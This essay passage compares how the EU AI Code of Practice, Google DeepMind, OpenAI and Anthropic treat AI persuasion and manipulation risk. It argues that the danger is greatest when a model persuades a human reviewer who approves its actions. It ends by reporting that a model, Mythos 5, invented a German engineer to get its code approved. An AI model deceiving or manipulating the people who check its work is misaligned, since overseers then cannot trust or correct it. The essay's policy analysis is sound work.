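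The European Commission published the general-purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers of AI models can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists four risks that developers must always assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter's definition of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A person who decides how much access an AI system gets could reasonably count as such a decision-maker.

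### What developers treat as a threshold

Large developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Google included it because such a model could do large-scale damage and because researchers can now measure at least part of the ability.

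Google concluded in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had not reached the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues' study explains the methods behind that result and adds much more data. In it, the model changed people's beliefs much more than it changed what they did with their money. The judgement that this falls short of severe harm is reasonable. But no experiment can show what effect on a one-dollar bet would correspond to a dangerous effect on a finance minister, so Google has to set the threshold by judgement.

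OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk in that category. The revised framework was to track only abilities that could cause severe harm in ways that are measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

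The field evidence gives this position some support. Kalla's covert chatbot hardly persuaded its users, the effects of single conversations faded, and covert campaigns struggled to find an audience. Harm that depends on persuading millions of people would probably build up slowly enough for a company to notice and respond.

The argument is much weaker for a reviewer. She is one person, the system already has her attention, and her approval may have immediate and irreversible effects. Rules against political campaigning bind OpenAI's customers, but they don't stop a model from misleading the person checking its work. OpenAI could reply that this belongs under the risk of a model escaping human control, which its framework treats separately. That reply is fair only if the tests for loss of control include attempts to persuade a human reviewer. A simulated reviewer is a poor substitute, since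 Wei and colleagues' simulated juror accepted far more than it should have.

Anthropic has been more tentative. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could pose risks but made no commitments about them, because it thought the ability was not yet understood well enough. That was defensible in 2024, before most of the large experiments. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and safety plans. Its clearest current statement on manipulation is in Claude's constitution, a January 2026 document on how its models should behave. Under the constitution, Claude may influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should treat it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing.

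A rule of conduct applies to every conversation, including those in which a weak model misleads a tired reviewer, whereas a threshold excludes models that fall below it. People have reversed decisions to kill on the advice of a robot that was guessing, so even a weak system can be persuasive. But writing a rule down doesn't make a model follow it. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released after the constitution, invented a German engineer to get its code approved.
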